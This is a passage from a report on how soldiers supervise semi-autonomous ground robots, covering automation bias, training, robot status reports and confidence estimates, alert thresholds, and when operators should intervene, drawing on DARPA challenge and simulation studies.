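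*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, the tendency to make omission and commission errors when an automated aid is imperfect. This is compatible with the results of Bahner and colleagues, who reduced omission errors but didn't eliminate them. A unit should not choose a long interval between checks merely because its supervisors have passed a training course.

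Explanations are still useful alongside experience. A presentation from the National Academies recommends teaching people how automation works, how it could fail and in what conditions, before they use it. Ososky and colleagues also cite a study in which forewarning people of a service robot's limits reduced how much its errors lowered their ratings of its service. Higher ratings don't necessarily mean better decisions about when to check, but a soldier who already knows that the robot stops in long grass has less reason to lose confidence in it elsewhere.

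Most of these studies involved people who watched the system throughout, so a unit that plans to check the robot only occasionally should also practice returning to it after other work. A trainer could give the supervisor another task for several minutes and meanwhile freeze the map, cut the link or let the robot reach a place it can't cross. Before looking at the display, the supervisor would say where he or she expects the robot to be and what it should be doing. Comparing the answer with the display would reveal gaps in the supervisor's mental model, and the trainer could repeat the exercise on different ground. Some trips should be uneventful, or trainees may learn to expect a failure every time.

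The convoy simulation showed that people differ in how much they gain from autonomy, so Barnes, Chen and Hill recommend fitting training to each person's aptitudes and experience, including experience with video games. Some people will need more practice than others, so this would mean letting each person supervise alone once they can predict the robot's behavior, rather than after a fixed number of hours.

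### What the rest of the squad needs to know

Squad members who don't supervise the robot don't need the whole list, but they will still form opinions about the robot. The gunners at Fort Carson saw the robots' self-driving as a problem, though they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners. A squad can pick up distrust or misplaced confidence from one person's stories, so everyone should see the robot both succeed and fail at least once.

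They also need to know who is supervising the robot and whose instructions count. In the third experiment by Bruemmer and colleagues, some drivers refused to turn when teammates told them to, because they thought it was better to let the robot choose the path. At other times, drivers overruled the robot. A squad can decide beforehand who may redirect the robot and who may only report what they see.

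Anyone who works near the robot needs to know how it moves, whether it detects a person lying in the grass, how much room to leave and how to stop it. They should not assume that operators can hear them through the robot. The Fort Carson robots had no microphones, so operators could not have heard a scout shouting a warning beside one. Nearby soldiers also need to know when a person has taken over the driving. During the Wingman exercise, an operator driving by hand with the controls at a very sensitive setting nearly backed the robot into a safety vehicle.

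The squad should also agree on how much risk to take to recover the robot. Ososky and colleagues mention a soldier in Iraq who ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. At least one other member should know everything the supervisor knows and be able to reach the controls. The Wingman crews asked for gunner controls they could move to another station if someone was wounded, so that nobody would have to get out of the vehicle to take over.

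## What should the robot report, and when should it ask for help?

Between checks, even a well-trained supervisor relies on what the robot reports. The robot should interrupt only with information that can't wait for the next check, and have the rest ready when the supervisor looks. It should ask for help when a person would probably make a better decision than its software, and early enough for the person to answer. Alerts and help requests let a supervisor check less often, but checks are still necessary because a robot can report only the problems it detects.

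### Four ways to hear from a robot

| Arrangement | Attention it takes | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant video | Nearly all of it | Anything outside the camera's view, and anything the watcher overlooks |
| Reports on request | A look whenever the supervisor chooses | Anything that happens while the supervisor is too busy to ask |
| Scheduled reports | A fixed amount, even when nothing has happened | Anything the report leaves out, and sudden dangers between reports |
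| Reports of changes | Very little while all is well | Anything the robot doesn't detect |

A report that takes 10 seconds to read and arrives every five minutes uses only 3 percent of a soldier's time, but it may arrive while the soldier is crossing a street under fire. Sending reports only on request avoids this problem, although soldiers in Barber and colleagues' simulation asked for them less often when they were busiest. On average, they asked about every 12 seconds.

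Reporting only changes takes the least attention, but silence is hard to interpret because the robot may have nothing to report, the radio link may be down, or the robot may have failed without detecting it. Engineers can rule out a dead link by adding a heartbeat, a short signal that the robot sends every few seconds. Software alerts the supervisor if the signal stops. But a robot driving steadily toward the wrong building still sends its heartbeat, so the supervisor also has to check where it is going.

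Under the illustrative rule for check intervals, new alerts that caught three-quarters of the silent failures would let a supervisor check half as often. If the supervisor stopped checking altogether, the remaining failures could last until somebody noticed that the supplies hadn't arrived.

### What a message should contain

A supply robot could send this message at 14:10:

> The robot has left the planned road because a fallen tree blocks it. It is now on the field track, with 1.2 km to go. It is expected to arrive at 14:24, nine minutes late, or as late as 14:40 if the track is wet.

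The message follows a model called situation awareness-based agent transparency, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. An agent here is a machine or program that acts toward goals, and transparency is how well it lets people see its state, reasons, expectations and uncertainty. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) explain in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* that the model's three levels are based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness.

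Level 1 covers the robot's current state, goals and plan. In the example, the sentence about the field track gives this information. From that sentence alone, the supervisor would know where the robot was but not whether it had taken a sensible detour or lost its way.

Level 2 covers the robot's reasons, including the features of its surroundings that help or hinder it. Reporting the fallen tree explains the detour and lets the supervisor question the robot's reason for it. A soldier who walked down that road ten minutes ago and saw no tree has reason to look at the camera picture.

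Level 3 covers the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. The arrival time lets the supervisor decide whether the people who need the supplies can wait that long. The warning about a wet track also suggests when to check next, so the supervisor can leave the robot alone until it reaches the low ground.

A soldier with two seconds to spare may need only the arrival time, so the display could put the expected outcome first and the reasons after it. The model specifies the information people need, but a designer still has to decide how to present it.

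### Three displays for one robot

Boyce and colleagues tested the model on 45 college students, who watched a simulated robot move across a map with a squad. One group of 15 saw only the robot's current status, shown as colored icons for its sensors, battery, mechanical condition and communications. A second group of 15 also saw the robot's reasons, shown as zones where shelling, radio conditions or terrain could help or harm it. The last 15 saw all of this plus a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route and shading that marked uncertain zones. The students answered each question 18 times over six scenarios.

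| | Status | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green now? | 92.4% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Which resources fell last? | 79.3% | 86.9% | 76.3% |
| When did the status last change? | 59.5% | 62.7% | 64.3% |
| What hazard did the robot last cross? | 37.1% | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| Why did the resources fall? | 30.8% | 85.5% | 79.2% |
| Trust score before and after | 54.6 → 52.7 | 57.2 → 60.7 | 61.5 → 60.1 |
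| Workload, out of 100 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 41.4 |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 66.5 | 78.4 | 70.4 |

The large differences on the questions about hazards and causes show little more than that people can read what a display gives them, because the status display did not contain the answers. On four questions that every group could answer, the groups averaged 78.2, 78.4 and 76.0 percent. A combined test showed a significant difference among the groups, but comparisons between individual groups did not.

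Trust rose only in the group that saw reasons without a forecast. The pattern across the three groups was barely significant, and again no two groups differed significantly. The researchers did not test whether trust matched the robot's reliability, so higher trust may not be an improvement. Workload and ease of use did not differ significantly between the groups.

When asked which parts of the display they found useful, 12 of the 15 students in the group with the forecast named the current status icons, 3 named the hazard zones, and nobody named the forecast or the uncertainty shading. Boyce and colleagues suggest making the forecast look less like the current status. They regard the experiment as a pilot because the groups were small. The students also had nothing to decide, so the experiment could not show whether any display would help a supervisor choose what to do.

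Later experiments gave people decisions to make and got better results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020) summarizes several. People working with a route-planning aid performed better, decided faster and were less complacent when it gave reasons for its suggestions. People using another planning aid made more correct decisions and fewer wrong ones when it gave reasons. Reasons probably help most when someone has to accept or reject a suggestion. Boyce and colleagues mention a conflicting result from their own laboratory: people who had a lot of information while planning routes went back to relying on the basic display.

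The Army program that Perelman and colleagues describe aimed to improve crews' understanding of robotic combat vehicles by 25 percent. The Army Research Laboratory's *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles* (2020) reports that active-duty soldiers tested the new displays and that engineers were adding the more mature ones to a test vehicle. It gives no figures for how much the soldiers' understanding improved.

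### How a robot estimates its own chances

A robot can forecast how a task will go by simulating it many times before setting out. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had a simulated robot do this 100 times for each route. A run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater, and lost one for every move.

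Suppose 80 of 100 simulated runs end at the goal with 70 points each, and the other 20 end in a crater with minus 110. The successful runs contribute 0.8 × 70 = 56 points to the average, and the failed ones take away 0.2 × 110 = 22. The software compares these two amounts, converts the result to a scale from −1 to 1, and reports one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good" confidence. The label reflects the size of the gains and losses as well as how often the robot succeeds, so a supervisor shouldn't read it as a probability. It also depends on the simulation's map, so a crater missing from the map can't lower the robot's confidence.

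Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to take this robot across a grid of roughly 30 by 7 squares. Participants could steer, let the robot drive itself or abort the mission, and they saw obstacles only near the robot or where it had already been. They started each task with 5 points, which determined their bonus pay. They lost all 5 if the robot entered a crater, 3 if they aborted, and a tenth of a point for each move they steered.

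The robot reported its calculated confidence to some participants and a label chosen at random to others. Everyone also did some tasks without reports. Teams failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with none, but people also aborted more missions when they had reports. Some of the failures may therefore have become aborted missions, which leave the supplies undelivered, rather than successes. Aborting can still be the right decision, particularly if the robot is expensive.

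People steered more when the robot reported low confidence and less when it reported high confidence, and they tended to do this even when the reports were random. A supervisor who is looking elsewhere is even less likely to notice that a confident report is wrong. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly with calculated reports, although Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, list increased trust among the results of an online navigation study.

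Developers can test a robot's confidence estimates before anyone relies on them. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich use two measures in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*. Discriminability is how well the estimates separate tasks that succeed from tasks that fail, and calibration is how closely they match the actual success rate. A robot that reports 80 percent confidence before every task and succeeds in 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help the supervisor choose which task to check.

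### Reassessing when something unexpected happens

Conlon and colleagues' robot reported its chances of success before it set out, and a fallen tree can make that report useless. The robot could repeat the calculation continuously, but this takes a lot of computing. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) instead have the robot compare what it observes with what it predicted, and reassess its chances only if the observation is surprising enough.

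Surprise can be measured as the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed, so a lower value means more surprise. If the robot's predicted position is 20 meters along the road, with a standard deviation of 2 meters, and its measured position is 16 meters, the value is about 0.046. With a threshold of 0.05, this observation would trigger a reassessment.

In simulated deliveries, a robot chose among three destinations on a map with craters and dust. When the map stayed the same, reassessing its first estimate made no significant difference. When the obstacles moved partway through, the robot that reassessed completed significantly more of its 100 deliveries than the one that didn't. In another test, the robot's confidence rose when obstacles disappeared. A supervisor who saw such a rise could wait longer before the next check.

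In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) found that comparing an observation with the prediction took 0.003 seconds, but a full reassessment, which ran a detailed simulator ten times, took 46 seconds on average. A robot moving at 1.5 meters per second would cover 69 meters in that time, so it would have to stop or send a report about a place it had already left. More sensitive thresholds made the confidence estimates more accurate but used more computing time.

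The simulated robot always received its exact position. If a real robot loses track of its position, its observations may still match its predictions, and it would then send no alert. The method reports some failures that would otherwise go unreported, but it can't catch one that corrupts the observations themselves.

### Where to set the alert threshold

A more sensitive threshold catches more problems but also raises more false alarms. Even if a robot's predictions are perfectly sound, the surprise value will fall below 0.05 in 5 percent of comparisons by chance.

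Suppose that a robot compares its position with its prediction once a minute for 100 hours, making 6,000 comparisons. During that time it has 50 real problems, each of which affects one comparison and shifts the robot's position by an average of three standard deviations. With normally distributed errors, the results would be:

| Threshold | False alarms | Problems caught | Problems missed | Alerts that are real | Time lost |
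|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 298 | 43 | 7 | 13% | 94 min |
| 0.01 | 60 | 33 | 17 | 35% | 62 min |
| 0.001 | 6 | 19 | 31 | 76% | 87 min |

The last column assumes that each false alarm takes 15 seconds of the supervisor's time. It also assumes that the supervisor still checks every 11 minutes, so a missed problem lasts five and a half minutes on average. Each of those minutes counts as half a minute of the supervisor's time. Under these assumptions, the middle threshold is best. If missed problems were more serious, for example because the robot was carrying blood for a wounded soldier, the most sensitive threshold could be better.

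The calculation assumes that the supervisor responds to every alert. At the most sensitive threshold, nearly nine in ten alerts are false, so a busy soldier may reasonably start to put off answering them. If the soldier ignored half of all alerts, about 21 real problems would get a response. That is fewer than the 33 at the middle threshold, assuming the soldier still answered every alert there. Conlon and colleagues tested their thresholds for accuracy and computing time, but not for how people respond to false alarms, so a unit would have to measure this with its own supervisors.

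A robot can also reduce false alarms without becoming less sensitive. It could reassess its chances of success whenever something unexpected happens, but alert the supervisor only if its confidence label changes. A robot that is two minutes late but whose confidence is still "good" could leave the delay for the supervisor to see at the next check.

An alert also has to reach someone who isn't looking at the display. Perelman and colleagues cite experiments in which adding sounds or vibrations to a visual task improved performance and shortened response times. For a soldier on foot, vibration may work better than sound, which could be drowned out by gunfire or give away the squad's position.

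### When asking for help is worthwhile

A help request takes more attention than an alert because somebody has to make a decision. Suppose a robot reaches a fork and has a 20 percent chance of choosing the wrong way, which would delay it by ten minutes. Choosing alone would delay it by two minutes on average. If a person would always choose correctly and needs 30 seconds to answer, the robot should ask. If its chance of being wrong is only 2 percent, the average delay from choosing alone is 12 seconds, and it should choose without asking.

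People don't always choose correctly either. The soldiers in Barber and colleagues' simulation chose the right route only 72 percent of the time with the better of two displays. If a supervisor did no better at this fork, asking would raise the chance of a wrong turn from 20 percent to 28 percent. The robot should ask only if the person has information the robot lacks, or can see something in the picture that its software can't recognize. The robot's confidence must again be well calibrated, because a robot that underestimates its chance of error will ask too rarely.

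The request should also come early. If a soldier usually needs two minutes to reach cover and look at the display, a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second should ask at least 180 meters before the fork. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Federal Aviation Administration design standard that applies the same idea to failing automation. The standard recommends that early warnings allow for the time people need to adjust.

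A useful request gives the choices, when the robot needs an answer and what it will do without one. A soldier can decide whether to break off other work after reading "Ford ahead, depth unknown. Cross or use the bridge, 12 minutes longer? Answer by 14:16 or I stop at the bank." If the message is only "Navigation error", the soldier has to open the display to find out what the question is.

### What to show someone who has been away

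A supervisor who returns after nine minutes needs to know what has changed since they last checked, how the robot's progress compares with the plan, and when the robot will next need a decision. A live map doesn't provide this information because it shows only where the robot is now.

People find it hard to keep track of changes even when they don't look away. In Boyce and colleagues' study, students watched the display throughout each scenario, yet scored only about 60 percent on the question of when the robot's status had last changed. A supervisor who was looking elsewhere has no memory of the change, so the display has to record it.

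For the supply robot, it might show:

- **Since your last look at 14:01:** left the road at 14:06 because of a fallen tree; lost the link for 40 seconds; battery down from 61 to 48 percent.
- **Against the plan:** 1.2 km to go; nine minutes late.
- **Next decision:** ford at 14:16; the robot will stop there if nobody answers.
- **Latest data:** 2 seconds old.

Showing the age of the data helps the supervisor notice a frozen display, like the stuck map icon in the Wingman exercise. The list should include the lost link even though it has been restored, because another outage may be likely nearby. The record should start from when this supervisor last checked, rather than from a fixed time. If another soldier takes over, that person needs the record of the whole trip.

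These recommendations are mostly inferred from what people overlook. Goodrich and colleagues came fairly close to testing them in an experiment that used Tetris to interrupt people managing robots, but they measured the robots' contacts with opponents, not how quickly people understood the situation when they returned. A direct test would take supervisors away for several minutes, change the robot's situation, and compare how soon they made a correct decision with and without a list of changes.

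### What published requirements ask for

Mavridou and colleagues collected 361 requirements for human-robot teams from 14 standards, reports and research papers, and sorted them into 21 subcategories. They then tested the scheme on another 448 requirements from 19 sources.

| Requirements about | First collection (361) | Second collection (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the robot's status | 35 | 40 |
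| Announcing a change of mode | 10 | 6 |
| Explaining decisions | 23 | 23 |
| Saying when a problem is beyond a decision aid | 3 | 0 |
| Recovering from failure | 11 | 1 |

The requirements on status and explanations cover much of the transparency model. One, from NASA, is that the system should show its current state, its projected future state and the uncertainty of that projection (for example, battery power against travel distance). Another is that decision aids should explain their reasons and the consequences of possible actions.

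There are far fewer requirements for the moments when a supervisor who is looking elsewhere most needs a report from the robot. The second collection has no requirement that a decision aid notify people when a situation is beyond its abilities, and only one on recovering from failure, which comes from social and service robotics. None of the 61 requirements for emergency and first response deals with explaining decisions or recovering from failure.

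These counts don't show how important each requirement is, and one binding rule could matter more than twenty recommendations. Mavridou and colleagues also chose the second set of sources for variety rather than completeness, and they sorted some related requirements, such as entering a safe mode, into other subcategories. Still, they found few requirements on failure, restart and handover in either collection, and they consider this a real gap. None of the 21 subcategories specifically covers bringing someone up to date after an absence. A unit that buys a robot and plans to check on it only occasionally would probably have to write that requirement itself.

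## When should the human step in?

When a robot asks for help, the supervisor at least knows it has a problem. Without a request, the supervisor may look at the display and find the robot standing still, or driving back and forth in one place. It may be about to free itself, or it may have been stuck for ten minutes. The supervisor has to judge whether it will recover alone, whether help would work, and what harm waiting would do.

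In September 2021, a legged robot called ANYmal C walked into a false wall in a cavern under Louisville, Kentucky. The wall gave a little and swung back, and the robot kept backing up and walking into it again for a few minutes, according to Popular Science's *These robots are DARPA’s hope for the future of cave warfare*. The robot belonged to Team Cerberus, which was competing in the final of the Subterranean Challenge, a DARPA contest in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as helmets and mannequins. Cerberus tied for first place with the Australian team CSIRO Data61 and won the tiebreak by one minute, so the minutes lost at the wall could easily have decided the result.

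### What waiting costs

Suppose stepping in takes the supervisor 40 seconds, including the time to understand the situation, and always works. As in the earlier examples, each second the robot loses counts as half a second of the supervisor's time. If the supervisor steps in at once, the total loss is 60 seconds, with 40 for the supervisor's time and 20 for the robot's delay.

The supervisor could instead return to other work and look again for 10 seconds a minute later. If the robot has freed itself by then, which takes 30 seconds on average, the total loss is only 25 seconds. If it is still stuck and the supervisor must step in, the total loss is 105 seconds. Waiting is therefore better on average if the robot has more than a 56 percent chance of freeing itself within the minute.

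That threshold depends on the mission. If the robot is carrying blood for a wounded soldier and each second it loses counts as two of the supervisor's, waiting is better only if the chance of recovery exceeds 75 percent. If half of all interventions send the robot to the wrong place, and correcting that takes another 100 seconds, the threshold falls to 35 percent. A supervisor who knows the robot's competence limits can estimate these chances better, but nobody will know them exactly.

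### Stepping in too early

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) examines when people step in and how much it helps. The study used the simulator and driving software of the CSIRO team that tied with Cerberus. Twenty-seven staff and doctoral students watched a tracked robot explore four simulated tunnels. The goal was to cover as much ground as possible. In each tunnel, participants could intervene once by placing a waypoint, a point on the map for the robot to drive to.

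The researchers had recorded the robot's runs beforehand, so everyone saw the same problems at the same times. The robot got stuck in a narrow passage in the first tunnel, at a dead end in the second and near an obstacle in the fourth. In the third it kept moving, but late in the run it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it hadn't. The researchers measured each person's timing against the moment when the robot had been stuck at the failure point for 10 seconds.

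The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants. The novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or coming close to a wall. One intermediate participant, by contrast, waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes solved a problem by itself in that time.

Most participants, whatever their experience, put the waypoint close to the robot. Experienced participants placed theirs consistently and pointed the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often pointed it the wrong way, which caused detours. In the first tunnel, they also sent it into a narrow passage.

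Each session ended when the participant placed the waypoint, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next. Human help generally let the robot explore more in the three tunnels where it had become stuck, especially when the participant was experienced. But over all four tunnels, the robot did not cover significantly more ground with a novice's help than alone, and some novices made things worse. In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Only a few people noticed and corrected its late mistake, and many of the others had probably used their one intervention before it happened.

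Novices both stepped in earlier and aimed worse, so the experiment can't show how much of their poorer result came from impatience. The statistics also overstate how certain the differences are, because each person contributed four interventions and the analysis appears to treat all 108 as if they came from different people. Even when analyzed this way, the effect of expertise on the area covered was only narrowly significant.

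Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they helped. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediate participants 4.2. A unit that picks its supervisor based on confidence could easily pick a novice.

Nearly everyone was willing to help if the robot asked, and most preferred the robot to start the exchange. Novices preferred this most strongly, but expertise made no significant difference. A help request would have been appropriate in the three tunnels where the robot stopped making progress. In the third, software able to recognize the mistake would presumably not have made it.

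### Why occasional checkers should be less patient

Jiang and colleagues had only five experienced participants, and nobody could place a second waypoint after seeing what the first one did. For occasional checking, a more important limitation is that everyone watched from start to finish, so they saw the robot get into trouble and knew how long it had been there. A supervisor who has just looked up from other work lacks this information and needs time to understand the situation before acting.

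The lesson about patience may not carry over to a supervisor who checks only occasionally. Suppose a robot halts ten times an hour for half a minute to plan a new path, and once every two hours gets stuck until someone steps in. Someone who watches continuously sees 20 harmless halts for every real one, so it makes sense to wait. A supervisor who checks every 11 minutes misses most of the harmless halts but always finds the real one, because it lasts until the next check. If this supervisor finds the robot standing still, the chance that it is really stuck is slightly more than half.

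The display could remove most of this uncertainty by showing how long the robot has been in the same place and how many times it has tried to get out. If the robot stopped eight seconds ago, it is probably worth waiting another half minute. If it has already made six attempts in four minutes, a seventh is unlikely to succeed.

### Stepping in too late

Real robots running the CSIRO team's software provide a better test of what is lost when the operator is absent. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) analyzed 16 search missions. Four were earlier hour-long runs in caves, where operators could intervene at any time but drove by hand for less than nine minutes in total.

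The other twelve missions were a controlled comparison. Three or four tracked and legged robots had half an hour to find 16 objects on a test site in Brisbane, where the researchers rearranged the course each day. Two operators, each with experience of about 100 runs, took turns. The operator could intervene at any time in half of the missions, while in the rest the same operator could only launch the robots and confirm what they found. The numbers below are the objects found within the half hour.

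| Course and operator | Operator could intervene | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |

The teams with an operator found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report 81 for the robots alone, but their lists for the individual missions add up to 79. The higher figure apparently includes two objects found after time ran out. With an operator, the robots also covered about 11 percent more ground and found their first object sooner, after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds.

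Most of the difference in objects came from a single pair of missions. On the second course, an added obstacle had created a narrow gap. The robots working alone failed to explore beyond it and found nothing new for nearly 13 minutes. An operator who watched this said that a short push past a chair, or a couple of waypoints, would probably have been enough. In the other five pairs, robots without help did almost as well as robots with an expert standing by.

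This result is encouraging for occasional checking. Noticing that the reports had stopped did not require continuous monitoring, and a single check during those 13 minutes could have recovered much of the loss, provided the human then acted instead of waiting for the robots to recover.

Some stops are harder to notice. One operator said he could not tell that a robot had a motor fault until he got around to looking at it and saw that it had not moved. He wanted alerts so that he could reach robots sooner.

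Operators also stepped in when no robot was stuck. They sent robots to unexplored branches, moved them away from areas that looked finished, and, when time was short, drove them faster than the software would. One operator said that a bad mood from earlier trouble with the robots may have made him want to intervene more often, and another mentioned panic. A supervisor who feels a strong urge to take over should probably look again at what the robot is doing.

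### Learning to leave robots alone

After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they had underestimated them and expected to intervene less. One concluded that it was best to leave them be "unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene." On the last course, the robots working alone found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner than the team with an operator. One operator suggested that newcomers should begin by watching the robots work alone.

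One operator recalled a cave run, separate from the twelve missions, in which the crew lost confidence in the software, took over by hand, and rolled robots over and damaged them. This is one person's recollection, with no record of what the robots would have done otherwise, but it shows that taking over can damage a robot that was only slow.

What the operators saw did not always justify their greater trust. In one mission, a legged robot walked into long grass and fell. The operator, who was not allowed to intervene, said he would have steered it away and might have prevented the fall. Both operators knew the system very well but still found some of its choices hard to understand. A new supervisor who watches a few good runs could come to trust the robot on ground where it is unreliable.

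### What an intervention takes from other work

Operators were slower to deal with the robots' reports when they could intervene. On average, they took 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new find, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not intervene. Submitting it took another 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds. The researchers hadn't asked anyone to hurry, so the delays may overstate the problem. The operators also rated the missions as significantly more demanding when they could intervene, even though they drove by hand for only about two minutes per run. One said, "As soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else."

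*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush et al., 2023) describes how the University of Colorado's Team MARBLE finished third in the 2021 underground final. One supervisor oversaw four robots, two wheeled and two legged, for an hour. Apart from launching the robots, the supervisor took over driving five times.

| Reason for driving by hand | Duration | Result |
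|---|---|---|
| Enter a narrow cave corridor | 4 min 0 s | Succeeded |
| Get through a foggy tunnel | 9 min 58 s | Succeeded |
| Keep a robot from leaving the course | 24 s | Succeeded |
| Walk down a set of stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failed because the radio link kept dropping |
| Keep another robot from leaving the course | 21 s | Succeeded |

These interventions took 18 minutes, or 30 percent of the hour. The corridor and the fog together led to eight of the team's 18 points, although the paper is inconsistent about which contributed six and which contributed two. The two short interventions were only precautions, because the software already treated the area outside the course as explored.

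The two valuable interventions took robots to places they would not have entered or could not have crossed autonomously. Someone looking only for stopped robots would have missed both opportunities. Both interventions also depended on the other robots working without help, one during the drive through the corridor and three during the ten minutes in the fog.

The supervisor spent the rest of the hour watching live video from the legged robots, reviewing their reports and submitting finds. In the last five minutes, the supervisor also searched saved pictures. Five of the team's 18 points came from objects that the robots' software had failed to report but the supervisor spotted in the video or saved pictures. Some of these five are apparently also among the eight that followed the interventions. But the supervisor overlooked three objects despite having received information about them, which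 Biggie and colleagues attribute to a heavy workload. One legged robot slipped on a rock and fell 22 seconds after the supervisor began driving the other toward the stairs. The fall may not have been preventable, but it is hard to watch for such problems while driving another robot.

The robots drove themselves for most of the hour, but this did not free up the supervisor, who still had to search. The supervisor's work was closer to continuously monitoring a team than to checking on it occasionally.

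### Manual control in 2026

The robots in these missions are now outdated, but people still control newer ones by hand. In November 2026, the University of Maryland's RoboScout team won the DARPA Triage Challenge, in which robots find and assess casualties after a simulated disaster. Its drones searched open ground, and three robot dogs searched inside buildings. The team used manual control for almost 40 percent of each run, just under the limit for an autonomy bonus, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026), which draws on a report by Ars Technica. UA.News' *У США університетська команда виграла $1,5 млн у конкурсі оборонного агентства* adds that the systems could act autonomously.

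The figure doesn't show how much help the robots needed, because the bonus gave the team a reason to stay under the limit but little reason to stay far below it. The robots also had to keep a camera pointed at a casualty's face to measure the pulse, which is a different job from exploring a tunnel.

The medics themselves could concentrate on the casualties. *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026) describes the color-coded pins they saw on their tablets. In an earlier field exercise, described in *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026), the robots searched for ten minutes before two medics went in, and one medic studied his tablet from the sideline. This kind of arrangement lets the people who use the robots' results focus on their own work, as long as somebody else is available to take the controls.

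Manual driving seems less necessary on open ground. Daigle (2026) reports in *Autonomous "Grand Challenge" program from DARPA reaching endpoint* that DARPA's off-road vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in tests in late 2025, though this is again the agency's own account. At Fort Knox, too, the operator gave the vehicles tasks instead of driving them.

### Choosing how to intervene

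Once a supervisor has decided to act, the choice is usually among four forms of intervention.

| Form | Attention it takes | When it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | A short look and a click on the map | The robot can move but has chosen a bad path | The point leads back into the trouble |
| Changed goal | A short look and a new task or search area | The robot works well but in the wrong place | It abandons something it was about to finish |
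| Manual driving | All of it, for as long as it lasts | The software can't handle the obstacle | The robot tips over, the link drops, or other work suffers |
| Emergency stop | One action | Harm is close | The robot is lost to the mission until someone restarts it |

Changing a robot's goal often achieves the most for the least operator attention. In the Brisbane missions where the operator could intervene, the robots spent 70 percent of the time in a mode where they drove themselves while the operator could assign tasks or mark priority areas. In the third simulated tunnel, the robot drove well but went back over areas it had already explored, and sending it to the unexplored branch would have fixed the mistake.

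Waypoints are useful when a robot hesitates at a gap it can fit through. The supervisor should choose the waypoint's direction as carefully as its location, because novices made mistakes with the direction. A waypoint needs the radio link only until the robot receives it, while manual driving needs the link throughout, as Team MARBLE found at the stairs.

Manual driving is best kept short. One Brisbane operator gave priority to robots that he could get past an obstacle in ten seconds and then return to autonomous control. A supervisor who drives for ten minutes has become a driver again. This can still be worthwhile, as it was in the fog, but a soldier on foot would need someone to stand guard throughout.

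After any intervention other than stopping the robot, the supervisor should check it again soon. In the simulated tunnels, robots helped by intermediate participants pulled ahead at first but then gained no further. A supervisor who saw the robot start moving and returned to other work for 11 minutes would have missed this.

### When waiting is wrong

The calculation for a stuck robot assumes that waiting causes only delay. That was true when ANYmal was stuck at its false wall, because another minute of walking into it only made the robot later. Before deciding to wait, the supervisor has to consider whether the robot could injure someone, or damage itself or its surroundings, in the meantime. If it could, the chance that it will recover by itself no longer matters much.

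The two situations can look alike on a display. In one Brisbane mission, a tracked robot got too close to temporary fencing and began pulling the netting into its tracks. On a map, it might have looked like any robot struggling in a tight spot, but every further attempt to get free would have made things worse. A robot spinning its wheels in mud may also be digging itself in, so a problem that was reversible a minute ago may no longer be.

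In such cases, the supervisor should stop the robot first and work out the problem afterwards, because waiting too long can lead to a death or the loss of the robot, while an unnecessary stop usually wastes only a few minutes. Some stops have a greater effect, however. A robot that needed a safety stop in Brisbane stayed out of action for the rest of the mission, which was more than ten minutes in one case. A robot that halts in the middle of a road can also be a danger, so the supervisor may have to move it to the verge before stopping it.

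The Brisbane missions had two emergency stops or falls with an operator in control and three without, too few to show which was safer. The operators could also be relaxed about danger because a safety pilot followed every robot, ready to stop it. One operator said he left that worry to the safety pilots. The other advised leaving the robots alone, but that advice also relied on someone always watching each robot from close by. A supervisor who checks every few minutes has no safety pilot, and can leave a robot alone that long only where it won't meet people or can reliably stop itself.

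## How many robots can one person check?

If each robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, the standard formula suggests that one person can look after 11 of them. Delays in answering the robots can bring the number down to 5. A soldier on foot who also has to watch a street may manage only 2.

### What happens to the spare time

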